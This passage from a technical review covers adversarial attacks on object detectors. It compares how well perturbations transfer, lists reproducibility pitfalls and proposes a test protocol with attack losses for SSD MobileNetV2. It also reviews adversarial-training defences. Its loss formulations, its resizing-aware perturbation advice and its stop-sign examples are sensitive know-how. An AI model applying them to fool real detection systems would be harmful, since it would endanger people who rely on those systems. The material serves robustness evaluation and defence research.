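| YOLOX | 7.5 / 7.7 | 10.7 / 8.4 | 63.4 / 89.3 |
| DINO | 2.3 / 2.8 | 2.8 / 3.6 | 12.4 / 29.9 |

On its two surrogates, CAA lowers CSR more than APloc, as expected of an attack on labels. On DETR it lowers APloc more than CSR, so its intended effect seems to transfer less well than its side effects. Winter and colleagues note that CAA sometimes produces spurious detections because it changes the context of the image, and these detections lower APloc.

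For EBAD, the gap between APloc and CSR again gives a minimum share of label flips. After the attack, Faster R-CNN has an APloc of 65.1 and a CSR of 42.3, so at least 23% of objects have a well-placed box with the wrong label. On DETR the values are 66.3 and 60.4, so the minimum is only 6%. On YOLOX and DINO, APloc is below CSR, so the scores don't establish whether EBAD flipped any labels.

On DINO, OSFD lowers CSR only from 96.9 to 84.9, so the detector still finds and correctly labels about 85% of the objects. But APloc falls to 63.0, so false or badly placed boxes must account for much of the damage. The scores don't show how many of these boxes are real detections that have shifted and how many mark objects that don't exist.

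PhantomSponges, the benchmark's universal attack, transfers well but does little damage. Winter and colleagues trained it on YOLOv3 with a separate set of VOC images. It reduced mAP by 16% of its original value on YOLOv3, by 17% to 19% on FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOX, and by only 2% on DINO. Its largest colour change averages 90 levels, so random noise of the same size might also do noticeable damage, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

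### Does a transformer protect a detector?

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors such as DINO. Their results support this for DINO but not for transformers in general. OSFD perturbations computed on YOLOv3 removed 89.5% of the mAP of DETR, which combines a transformer with a ResNet-50 backbone. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, lost 85.5%. DINO uses transformers both in its backbone and after it, but it also has a larger backbone than Mask R-CNN and the highest clean accuracy in the benchmark.

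Clean accuracy could partly explain the differences. Among the six detectors other than YOLOv3, ranking by clean mAP gives the same order as ranking by resistance to this attack, with FCOS lowest and DINO highest. But accuracy can't be the only cause, since DINO's clean mAP is just 2.1 points higher than YOLOX's, yet DINO loses 27% of its mAP under attack and YOLOX loses 84%.

Winter and colleagues suggest that YOLOX and DINO are robust partly because they never served as surrogates. This doesn't explain DINO's result under OSFD, because FCOS, DETR and YOLOX never served as surrogates either, and all three lost between 84% and 93%.

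The choice of surrogate seems to matter more. OSFD perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, removed 15.4% of DINO's mAP. Those computed on Mask R-CNN removed 40.2%, and its Swin-T backbone is a smaller version of DINO's Swin-L. The shared backbone family probably explains the gap, but the two surrogates also differ in other ways. Testing the attack on versions of DINO with different backbones but the same head would isolate the backbone's effect.

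DINO is also easy to attack when the attacker has its weights, as Yahn and colleagues showed with AFOG. The benchmark couldn't easily use DINO as a surrogate because the code for CAA, EBAD and OSFD depends on older versions of MMDetection, a library of detectors, that don't include DINO. A perturbation computed on a detector more similar to DINO might transfer to it much better.

### MobileNetV2 and detectors trained with text

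The survey by Nguyen and colleagues adds two kinds of detector that the benchmark lacks. The first is YOLOv3 with a MobileNetV2 backbone. The second includes GLIP and Grounding DINO, which were trained on images paired with text before detecting COCO objects.

In their first transfer experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on 500 COCO images with a budget of 10 and at most ten queries. They used each of seven detectors in turn as the surrogate and as the target. The table gives the percentage of mAP lost when the attack used the target's own weights, and the loss averaged over the other six detectors as surrogates. The last column comes from a separate test with random noise on all 5,000 validation images, so the comparison with noise is approximate.

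| Target | Own weights | Average of other surrogates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 17.44 | 9.96 | 5.85 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 22.83 | 5.10 | 2.84 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV2 | 43.38 | 4.41 | 2.41 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 27.40 | 11.10 | 5.78 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 18.27 | 6.62 | 4.41 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 8.01 | 7.85 | 5.54 |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 14.85 | 4.58 | 3.26 |

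Transferred perturbations did only about 1.4 to 1.9 times as much damage as random noise. But EBAD is designed to make detectors give objects a chosen label, and mAP doesn't measure how often that happens.

The YOLOv3 detector with a MobileNetV2 backbone lost the most mAP when the attacker had its weights and the least when the perturbations were made on another detector. This is direct evidence about MobileNetV2, though with YOLOv3's head instead of SSDLite's. The best surrogate for this detector was YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone, which caused a loss of 7.58%. The MobileNetV2 version was also the best surrogate for the Darknet-53 version, by a small margin. An attacker without the weights of a MobileNetV2 detector may therefore do better with a surrogate that has the same head than with a generally stronger detector.

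In the white-box column, the MobileNetV2 version also lost nearly twice as much accuracy as the Darknet-53 version, which may suggest that small networks are easier to attack. But this result comes from only one attack, EBAD, and the survey doesn't report the MobileNetV2 version's clean accuracy. With TOG, the smaller MobileNetV1 detector and the Darknet-53 detector both lost almost all their accuracy.

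Perturbations can transfer poorly even between detectors that share a backbone. A perturbation from Faster R-CNN removed 19.05% of RetinaNet's mAP but only 6.57% of FCOS's and 7.37% of DETR's, although all four use ResNet-50.

Nguyen and colleagues count DETR among the detectors that are relatively robust even when the attacker has their weights. But perturbations computed on RetinaNet (8.81%) and the MobileNetV2 detector (8.17%) damaged DETR slightly more than one computed on DETR itself. An attack that uses the target's own weights should have an advantage, so EBAD probably optimised poorly on DETR. AFOG, a stronger white-box attack, did far more damage to the same type of detector.

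More queries don't necessarily increase the damage. With Faster R-CNN as both surrogate and target, EBAD reduced mAP by 24.26% after one query and by 22.37% after ten. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average perturbation began near the limit of 10 levels and shrank to about 5. Their reimplementation of TOG's untargeted mode, which unlike EBAD aims to damage detection in general, reduced mAP by 55.59% in ten steps.

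### More surrogates, newer detectors and small objects

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues computed perturbations on surrogate detectors while EBAD queried RetinaNet, then tested the perturbed images on 23 detectors. They used either two surrogates (Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3) or four (those two plus SSD and FCOS). The table shows the percentage of mAP lost at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for some of the detectors that EBAD hadn't used.

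| Target | Random noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.32 | 15.14 | 23.29 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.54 | 16.61 | 25.47 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV2 | 2.41 | 7.03 | 9.45 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.78 | 7.41 | 9.88 |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 3.26 | 7.07 | 10.47 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.94 | 4.26 | 6.33 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.45 | 4.12 | 6.06 |

Perturbations made with four surrogate detectors did more damage to every unseen detector than those made with two. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of the larger group. But the number of surrogates also changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether four similar detectors would have worked as well.

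They also observe that newer detectors lose less mAP, and suggest that architecture, training methods and larger datasets may all contribute. Pretraining with text doesn't seem to be necessary for the smaller loss, since RTMDet-L, a recent convolutional detector pretrained without text, loses about as much as GLIP with Swin-T. Using a transformer isn't enough on its own, since DETR loses as much as the older Faster R-CNN.

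The newer detectors do better partly because they tolerate disturbed images better in general. GLIP loses less to the two-surrogate attack with the larger Swin-L backbone than with Swin-T, but it also loses less to random noise, and the attack does about 2.2 times as much damage as noise with either backbone. The ratio is 2.0 for RTMDet-L and 1.7 for Grounding DINO, compared with 2.8 to 3.0 for Faster R-CNN, DETR and the MobileNetV2 detector. By this ratio, the newer detectors still do better, but by a smaller margin. The MobileNetV2 detector's ratio is about as high as those of Faster R-CNN and DETR, so its low losses don't reflect unusual resistance to adversarial perturbations.

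A surrogate more similar to the target may help, as with DINO in the benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues also computed perturbations on YOLOv3 and GLIP with Swin-T. These removed 7.95% of the mAP of Grounding DINO with Swin-T, compared with 5.82% for perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. On Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101, the perturbations from the pair with GLIP removed less (12.15% compared with 15.14%). Perturbations from the four older surrogates removed 9.14% of Grounding DINO's mAP, more than those from either pair.

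Transferred perturbations reduce scores more for small objects than for large ones on nearly all of these detectors. The two-surrogate attack removed 15.09% of the MobileNetV2 detector's score for objects smaller than 32×32 pixels, compared with 6.57% for objects larger than 96×96. For Grounding DINO with Swin-B, the figures were 11.89% and 1.46%.

Displaced boxes could account for part of this difference. The scores for each object size are averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so even small displacements can lower them. Shifting a box sideways by 2 pixels lowers its IoU to 0.82 if it is 20 pixels wide, but only to 0.98 if it is 200 pixels wide. Small objects may also disappear or lose their labels more easily. The survey doesn't break down the effect of noise by object size, so it's unclear whether small objects are especially vulnerable to adversarial perturbations or to any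 disturbance.

### Other datasets

In both evaluations, the surrogate and target detectors were trained on COCO. An attacker's COCO-trained surrogate would have less in common with a target trained on other data, such as a company's own driving images. Winter and colleagues describe transfer across datasets as an open question.

One of their experiments offers indirect evidence. They fine-tuned the COCO-trained YOLOv3 on clean VOC images for 50 epochs as a baseline for their work on defences. The table shows its mAP on the VOC test set before and after fine-tuning.

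| Test images | mAP before fine-tuning | mAP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 22.0 | 48.7 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 18.1 | 28.1 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 12.3 | 28.0 |
| OSFD on YOLOv3 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| OSFD on Faster R-CNN | 22.4 | 23.3 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the mAP under EBAD at ε = 10 without changing the clean score. Most of the recovery was in the labels. CSR rose from 42.1 to 60.9, while APloc rose only from 64.7 to 65.6. Faster R-CNN's mAP under the same attack improved less, from 28.9 to 38.0.

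Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to a smaller domain gap, meaning the detector's training images now resemble the test images more closely. A detector might well separate classes by a wider margin on familiar kinds of images, in which case a small perturbation would flip fewer labels.

But fine-tuning also changes the weights. If the test perturbations were computed on the original YOLOv3, the higher score may only mean that they transferred badly to the fine-tuned model. The paper doesn't say whether Winter and colleagues recomputed them. The OSFD results fit this explanation, because OSFD transfers best between detectors and also weakened least when the weights changed. This isn't conclusive, since OSFD targets features and false detections, which a wider margin between classes might not affect much.

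The set of classes could also matter. VOC has only 20 of COCO's 80 classes, so training on VOC doesn't teach the detector to predict "giraffe" or "surfboard". A perturbation that pushes an object towards one of the 60 missing classes may fail even if the features are as vulnerable as before.

Recomputing the EBAD perturbations on the fine-tuned weights would help distinguish these explanations. If mAP fell back to around 22, the gain came from outdated perturbations. If it stayed near 49, the detector had become harder to attack, either because the domain gap was smaller or because fewer target classes remained. Another test would be to fine-tune the detector on more COCO images, which changes the weights but not the domain or the classes, and attack it with the old perturbations.

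The difference between the two evaluations is consistent with a domain gap but could also have other explanations. With a budget of 10, EBAD removed 71% of YOLOv3's mAP on VOC images in the benchmark, but only about 20% on COCO images in the survey, although the detectors were trained on COCO in both cases. The survey limited EBAD to ten queries. COCO images also tend to contain more objects, so an attack that relabels one of them leaves a larger share of the detections intact.

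## Why do results change when an attack is repeated, and how should it be tested?

Results usually change because the second test uses different weights, alters the attacked image before it reaches the detector, or counts errors with different settings. A higher score after the attack therefore doesn't necessarily mean the detector is more robust. While choosing attacks for their 2026 benchmark, Winter and colleagues re-tested TOG and AFOG, and both results differed greatly from the published ones.

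### TOG on two versions of YOLOv3

Winter and colleagues tested TOG's perturbations on two YOLOv3 models, one from TOG's own code and one from MMDetection. The table compares their mAP values with those Chow and colleagues published for YOLOv3 on VOC.

| TOG mode | Published score | Re-test on TOG's YOLOv3 | Re-test on MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 78.72 | 75.84 |
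| Untargeted | 0.56 | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Fabrication | 0.25 | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Vanishing | 0.32 | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Mislabelling, second-highest class | 3.15 | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, lowest class | 2.80 | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The last column measures transfer between two models rather than a rerun of the attack. The models have the same architecture but different weights, so a perturbation that follows the gradient of one doesn't follow the gradient of the other. The untargeted attack reduced mAP by 98% on TOG's own model and by 22% on MMDetection's YOLOv3. A rerun on MMDetection's model would have to compute new perturbations with that model's weights.

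The middle column differs from the published results. The untargeted attack worked almost as well as before, but the other modes left between 16 and 37 points of mAP, where Chow and colleagues had reported about 3 or less. The clean score is also 4.7 points lower, so something besides the attack differs too, which may be the weights, the preprocessing or the scoring code. Part of the gap for fabrication could arise because Chow and colleagues used that name for two different update rules.

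### AFOG after resizing

Winter and colleagues used AFOG to attack DETR on VOC 2007 images, using DETR's own weights and allowing changes of up to 30 colour levels. DETR's mAP is 80.3 on clean images. It fell to 13.2 on the resized images that AFOG works with, but only to 66.6 when they returned the same images to their original size. The attack's effect therefore shrank from 67 points to 14. Testing clean images resized in the same way would show whether some of the remaining 14 points come from the resizing itself.

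An image at its original size can't hold all the detail of a perturbation computed at a larger size. DETR's standard preprocessing enlarges a 500×375 photograph to about 1,067×800, which has 4.6 times as many pixels. If AFOG computes its perturbation at that size, returning to 500×375 merges or discards most of the values. Two neighbouring changes of +8 and −8 average to zero, while a uniform change of +8 across a patch ten pixels wide survives almost unchanged. DETR then enlarges the photograph again, but this can't restore the lost detail.

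An attacker can avoid the problem by perturbing the original photograph and treating the resizing as the detector's first layer. Bilinear interpolation, a common resizing method, makes each new pixel a weighted average of nearby old ones. It is therefore a matrix $R$ that acts on the image $x$, and the gradient passes through it:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = R^{\top}\,\nabla_{Rx}\,\mathcal{L}.$$

An attack that includes the resizing uses its perturbation budget only on changes that reach the detector. The AFOG result therefore covers only one way of running the attack, and DETR may be just as vulnerable to a version with the resizing included.

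### Tiny changes and large patterns

Lu and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in 2017. They halved the resolution of attacked images, restored the original size and ran Faster R-CNN again. The table shows how often the detector found the stop sign. They stuck the "printed" patterns to a real sign and filmed it from a car.

| Pattern | Ordinary sign | Attacked sign | Attacked sign after halving and restoring |
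|---|---|---|---|
| Made for a single image | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Made for many video frames, pattern 1 | 110 of 110 | 1 of 110 | 8 of 110 |
| Made for many video frames, pattern 2 | 110 of 110 | 10 of 110 | 18 of 110 |
| Made for many video frames, pattern 3 | 40 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Pattern 1, printed | 109 of 187 | 121 of 185 | 118 of 185 |
| Pattern 2, printed | 77 of 159 | 86 of 201 | 84 of 201 |
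| Pattern 3, printed | 151 of 205 | 78 of 209 | 72 of 209 |

In a test of only ten images, tiny changes made for one image stopped working completely. Patterns made for many frames still worked, but making them work at different distances and angles took plainly visible changes to the sign. Lu and colleagues suspect that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which any processing can disturb, while obvious patterns work because the detector recognises something in them.

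Printed attacks required even larger changes. The detector found printed pattern 1 in 65% of frames and an ordinary sign nearby in 58%, so there is no evidence that this pattern worked. Without the ordinary sign for comparison, a reader might take the 35% of frames in which the detector missed pattern 1 as the attack's success rate. Only pattern 3, by far the most extreme, made a clear difference, with the detector finding it in 37% of frames and the ordinary sign in 74%. The ordinary signs were also harder to detect because they were smaller, 20 inches across instead of 30.

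A perturbation too faint to print can still matter outside the laboratory. In *A Man-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (2022, revised 2023), Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström showed that digital perturbations can reach a running detector through its camera connection.

### Rounding and file formats

Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but almost all of the 35 attack methods that Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) analysed in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* work with fractional values. They warn that the resulting images can fool a classifier in memory but no longer fool it once software converts them into valid images.

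Rounding matters most for very small perturbations. If an attack raises a pixel value from 100 to 100.4, rounding to the nearest whole number restores 100. Rounding therefore removes any attack that changes every value by less than 0.5.

Above that size, rounding errors mostly cancel out because they behave roughly like random noise of 0.29 levels per value. A 320×320 image has 307,200 values. If the gradients were equal across all of them, the same linear estimate as for random noise would give a perturbation of one level in the right direction about 1,900 times the effect of typical rounding errors. The real ratio is lower because gradients are uneven, but rounding alone is unlikely to explain a large drop in success at a budget of 8.

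The classifier experiments in *Walking on the Edge* (2019) fit this estimate. Rounding made almost no difference to large perturbations, but it lowered the success of attacks that stop just past the boundary between two classes, because it sometimes moved the image back across. Rounding could also undo an attack that moves a box only just past the IoU threshold.

The rounding method also affects the results. Some software drops the decimals instead of rounding to the nearest whole number, which cancels small increases and enlarges small decreases. If a pixel value starts at 100, a change to 100.9 is saved as 100, while a change to 99.9 is saved as 99. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, so that rounding helps the attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* counts an attack as successful only if it still works after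 rounding, and tests on detectors should do the same.

JPEG compression damages a perturbation more than rounding does. It splits the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, converts each block into coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. It also usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Much of a faint perturbation consists of fine patterns and small colour changes, and Winter and colleagues note that JPEG can weaken perturbations incidentally. This can easily happen by accident, since COCO and VOC photographs are JPEG files and a script may save the attacked copy in the same format. PNG avoids this loss because it stores whole-number pixel values exactly.

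### Software settings that change the score without an attack

*SysNoise* (2023) measures how much a detector's score falls when it runs on different software than it was trained with. One of the tested detectors is Faster R-CNN with a MobileNetV2 backbone. The table shows the loss in mAP on COCO without any attack.

| What changes | MobileNetV2 (clean mAP 30.32) | ResNet-50 (clean mAP 37.36) |
|---|---|---|
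| Software that decodes the JPEG file, average | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Resizing method, average (worst case) | 0.38 (1.14) | 1.12 (3.15) |
| Colour conversion | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Upsampling inside the detector | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Calculation of the final box | 2.23 | 2.39 |
| All changes together | 3.45 | 10.67 |

The combined loss for ResNet-50 also includes a difference in its max-pooling layer, which MobileNetV2 doesn't have.

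For MobileNetV2, the largest single loss comes from whether the software adds 1 when it calculates the box. Some programs count a box from pixel 10 to pixel 29 as 19 pixels wide, others as 20. If a box that should be 20 pixels square grows by one pixel in each direction, its IoU with the true box falls to 0.91. The detection then fails at the strictest COCO threshold of 0.95, and a careless tester could wrongly attribute the failure to the attack.

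These losses are smaller than those from a strong white-box attack but can be as large as those from weak transferred attacks. Changing the box calculation removes 7.4% of the MobileNetV2 detector's mAP. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, EBAD perturbations computed on other detectors removed an average of 4.4% from YOLOv3 with MobileNetV2. The detector heads and the tests differ, but a software mismatch could clearly hide or imitate an effect of that size.

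Normalisation, the conversion of pixel values to the scale that the network takes as input, can change the strength of the attack. Many MobileNetV2 models use values from −1 to 1. On this scale, a budget of 8 levels is 8/127.5, or about 0.063, so someone who enters 8/255 (0.031) has halved the budget. A worse mistake is to limit the attacked values to the range from 0 to 1, as one would for other models. Every value darker than mid-grey then becomes mid-grey, and the detector fails because the image has lost its dark detail. Measuring the largest difference between the original and the saved image would reveal both mistakes.

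A detector's thresholds can change an attack's success rate even when the image stays the same. Lu and colleagues thought the face detector they attacked reported faces too readily, so they raised its confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 and its NMS limit from 0.15 to 0.3. The new settings may be reasonable for clean images, but the success rate applies only to those settings.

### Data, code and attack libraries

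Attack papers test on different images. OSFD's original evaluation, for example, used only 2,000 images from VOC 2012. Copying ε from another paper also doesn't reproduce the same attack strength, because attacks such as EBAD and CAA define ε differently.

Missing code makes these differences hard to trace. Winter and colleagues list 12 recent attacks on detectors, five of them without public code. Repeating one of those five means writing the code from scratch and guessing any settings that the paper leaves out. The public code for EBAD, CAA and OSFD uses an old version of MMDetection and has to be adapted to attack detectors which that version lacks.

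The same attack can give different results in different libraries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack gets an "optimality" score, which measures how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks combined, over a range of budgets. On the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, APGD, an automatic version of PGD, scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but only 26% in ART. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Some library attacks also crashed or mixed up class numbers.

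The underlying benchmark, *AttackBench* (2024), covers only image classifiers, so its scores don't show which library works best on detectors. But there are more ways to make the same mistakes with detectors. COCO's annotation files number its 80 classes from 1 to 90 with gaps, whereas many detectors number them consecutively, and SSD adds a class for background. If the attack and the scoring code use different numbering, a correct "dog" may count as a label flip. Running the whole test on unattacked images would expose this error, because almost no labels should flip.

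### A test for a pretrained SSD MobileNetV2

A good test should show how often each type of error occurs on one fixed detector, and whether the errors still occur after the image is saved. It could follow these steps.

1. **Fix the detector.** Record the exact weights file, the software versions, the input size, the resizing method, the order of the colour channels, the normalisation and the thresholds. Then measure the clean mAP. If it differs noticeably from the published score for those weights, find the cause before running any attack.
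2. **Choose the objects.** Save and reload the clean images, and keep only objects that the detector finds in the right place with the right label. Set some images aside for tuning the attack, and use the rest for the results.
3. **Compute the perturbations.** Attack one object at a time with a label-only, a box-only and a joint loss. Use budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, since nearly every attack may succeed at 8. Perturb the photograph at its original size, with the detector's resizing inside the attack.
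4. **Save and reload.** Write each result to a PNG file, check the largest pixel change, and run the complete detector on the file, including NMS. Test a JPEG copy separately.
5. **Count the errors.** Match the new detections to the original object and record one outcome for each object: still correct, label flip, box displacement, joint error or disappearance.
6. **Run the controls.** Put random noise through the same steps with the same budgets. Also test clean JPEG copies, since compression alone can cause errors.

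The label-only loss can't simply be SSD's classification loss, which also rises when an object turns into background. For an object of class $y$, let $A$ be the anchors whose predicted boxes overlap it by an IoU of more than 0.5 on the clean image. For each anchor $j$ in $A$, with logits $z_{j,c}$ and background class $bg$, one can define

$$m_j = \max_{c \notin \{y,\,bg\}} z_{j,c} - \max(z_{j,y},\, z_{j,bg}), \qquad h_j = z_{j,y} - \max_{c \ne y} z_{j,c}.$$

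The margin $m_j$ is positive when a wrong object class has a higher score than both the true class and background. The margin $h_j$ is positive when the true class still has the highest score. The smooth L1 localisation loss of anchor $j$ is $\ell_j$. The attack can increase one of three sums.

| Aim | Sum over the anchors in $A$ |
|---|---|
| Label only | $\min(m_j, \kappa) - \lambda\,\ell_j$ |
| Box only | $\min(h_j, \kappa) + \lambda\,\ell_j$ |
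| Joint error | $\min(m_j, \kappa) + \lambda\,\ell_j$ |

The label-only loss is designed to keep the box in place, and the box-only loss is designed to keep the label. The cap $\kappa$ stops the attack from using its perturbation on a label that is already clearly wrong or already safe. A cap on $\ell_j$ does the same for a box that has already moved far enough. The tuning images can be used to choose $\lambda$ and the caps. For versions of SSD that score each class independently, the confidence threshold should replace the background score.

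These losses follow from the definitions of the errors, but their success rates on MobileNetV2 are unknown. They also leave out NMS, and an anchor outside $A$ could still produce a correct box after the attack. The counts in step 5 would reveal such failures.

Each loss should get the same number of gradient steps. Cinà and colleagues count every forward and backward pass, so that an attack can't score better just by running longer. They also keep the best result from each run instead of the last one. For a joint error, this means checking the rounded image every few steps and keeping the first one that produces both errors.

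Testing 1,000 objects with three losses, four budgets, three random starts and 20 steps per attack would take 720,000 gradient steps. The attacks would take about 12 hours on one graphics card, not counting the checks along the way, if they ran at TOG's speed on YOLOv3 with MobileNetV1 (0.59 seconds for ten steps).

### Seeds, intervals and chance

Many attacks start from random noise, so two runs on the same image can give different results. Wu and colleagues ran their attack five times from random starts and once from the unchanged image. Only one of the five random starts gave a stronger attack than the unchanged image did, as measured by the change in confidence and the number of false boxes. A test with a single random start could therefore have suggested that random starts work better.

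The average success rate over all starts differs from the share of objects on which at least one start succeeds, which tends to rise with more starts. A test that reports this share should therefore give random noise the same number of tries. If each try with noise has a 2% chance of displacing a box, three independent tries have a 5.9% chance of displacing it at least once.

A confidence interval shows how much the result might change with other images. If 50 of 1,000 objects have joint errors, the usual 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. That calculation treats the objects as independent, but objects in the same photograph share its lighting, blur and background. With four objects per image and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of

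$$1 + (4-1)\times 0.3 = 1.9,$$

which widens the interval to between 3.1% and 6.9%. In practice, one can draw whole images at random from the test set, with repetition, recalculate the rate each time and use the spread of the results. To compare two losses, one should calculate the difference on the same images, since some photographs are easy to attack with any loss.

The counts can also show whether the two errors occur together more often than expected by chance. Suppose that 1,000 objects still have a box after the attack, 400 with a wrong label and 200 with a displaced box. If the errors were independent, about 80 objects would have both, so a count of 150 would suggest that they are linked. This might happen because one change in the features causes both errors, or because small and blurred objects are more prone to both. Comparing only objects of similar size and clean confidence would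 help separate these explanations.

Testers should save every detection, including low-confidence ones, so that anyone can recount the errors at other thresholds without repeating the attack. *Out-of-the-box* similarly uses fixed seeds, stores detections for the entire dataset and reports success rates at several thresholds.

### Weights and software for the test

Two public collections have offered suitable weights trained on COCO. MMDetection has an SSDLite model with a MobileNetV2 backbone and 320×320 input, which is close to the detector of Sandler and colleagues. TensorFlow's detection model zoo has an SSD MobileNetV2 model with the same input size, but it depends on an older detection library and may need an old software environment. Torchvision, another common source of pretrained detectors, combines SSDLite with MobileNetV3, so testing that model wouldn't answer the question about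 MobileNetV2. Downloads and software support change, so testers should keep a copy of the weights file.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) introduces DetecBench, the closest match among attack tools. It builds on MMDetection and supports all of MMDetection's detectors, so it should be able to attack the SSDLite model. It includes PGD, the closely related iterative attack BIM, and common image corruptions such as noise and JPEG compression. Its published results cover 61 detectors but include only mAP, so the three losses and the counts for each error would have to be added.

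ART also has interfaces for object detectors, including models in Torchvision's format, but connecting an MMDetection or TensorFlow model would probably require extra code. The low APGD score on classifiers is a reason to check any ART attack against a second implementation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* describes two other libraries, Torchattacks and Foolbox, as focused on classification.

Writing the PGD loop in the detector's framework may be the simplest option for this test. The loop is short, and most of the work is in preprocessing, matching boxes and setting up the controls. A useful first check is to run the loop on a few images with a budget of 8 and the ordinary detection loss. On an undefended SSD, the mAP should fall close to zero. If it doesn't, the code probably contains a mistake.

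## Do defences protect both the label and the box?

Training a detector on attacked images protects both its labels and its boxes, but unevenly. In early experiments on SSD, attacks on labels still did more damage than attacks on boxes. In the 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues, detectors were most robust to the kind of damage used in their training. Some published scores probably overstate the protection, because the tests seem to reuse perturbations made for the undefended detector.

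### Choosing between a label attack and a box attack

Adversarial training replaces training images with attacked versions and keeps the correct labels and boxes. For an image $x$ with labels $y$ and boxes $b$, it looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y, b)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the detector gives the right answer anyway.

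The obvious version for a detector attacks the summed loss. Zhang and Wang expected this to work badly, because the gradients of the label and box terms partly conflict. Their method attacks the two terms separately. Each training step works as follows:

1. Move the image to a random point within the budget.
2. From there, take one gradient step that raises the classification loss and, on a second copy, one that raises the localisation loss.
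3. Compute the full detection loss of both copies and keep the copy with the higher loss.
4. Update the weights on that copy.

Suppose the label attack produces a classification loss of 6 and a localisation loss of 1, while the box attack produces a classification loss of 2 and a localisation loss of 3. The detector trains on the label attack because its total loss is higher, at 7 compared with 5. This choice depends on the scale of the two losses, so if classification losses are generally larger, the detector will train mostly on label attacks.

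The table gives the mAP of their SSD on VOC, with a VGG-16 backbone and a budget of 8.

| Training images | Clean | Label attack | Box attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Label attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| The stronger of the two, per image | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

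Choosing the stronger attack gave the best or nearly the best score in every attacked column, but it lowered clean mAP by 24 points. Attacking the summed loss lowered clean mAP even more and gave less protection.

Oddly, the detector trained only on box attacks seems to resist label attacks slightly better than the one trained on label attacks (23.7 against 21.8). Chen and colleagues list detectors of the same two kinds, with the same clean scores, but report the expected order under a ten-step label attack, with 14.6 for the detector trained on box attacks and 23.6 for the one trained on label attacks. Their result also fits the DAG column, where the detector trained on box attacks does worst of the four defended ones. Training on box attacks alone therefore seems to protect labels poorly.

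### Balancing the objects and the classes

Chen and colleagues object that an image made to attack either the labels or the boxes may not attack both effectively. They train on attacks that raise both losses at once, using the same caps and class averages that strengthen their attack. In the table, "object caps" means that no single object can dominate the loss, and "class balance" adds averaging within each class. All scores are mAP for SSD with VGG-16, and the attacks use a budget of 8 and ten steps.

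| Data and training method | Clean | Label attack | Box attack | Class-balanced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, no defence | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| VOC, Zhang and Wang's method | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 18.2 |
| VOC, object caps | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 20.3 |
| VOC, class balance | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 |
| COCO, no defence | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| COCO, Zhang and Wang's method | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
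| COCO, object caps | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| COCO, class balance | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

On VOC, the new methods improve the scores under attack by about two points at most, and the clean score by about five. Balancing the classes helps only on COCO, where images tend to contain more classes. Even on COCO, the defended detector loses nearly half of its clean mAP.

In every defended row, mAP is lower under the label attack than under the box attack. But SSD's classification loss also rises when the detector classifies an object as background, so some of the extra drop in mAP may come from missed objects rather than wrong labels.

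The caps give the trainer some control over which output the training protects. In tests of the caps alone, a detector trained without them scored 17.3 under the label attack and 31.0 under the box attack. Capping both losses at 6 raised these scores to 21.8 and 33.4, with a clean score of 43.0. Capping the classification loss at 2 and the localisation loss at 6 gave 22.6 and 30.2, which is less protection for the boxes, but the clean score rose to 52.9. That looks like the better trade-off, yet Chen and colleagues capped both losses at 6 in their final methods.

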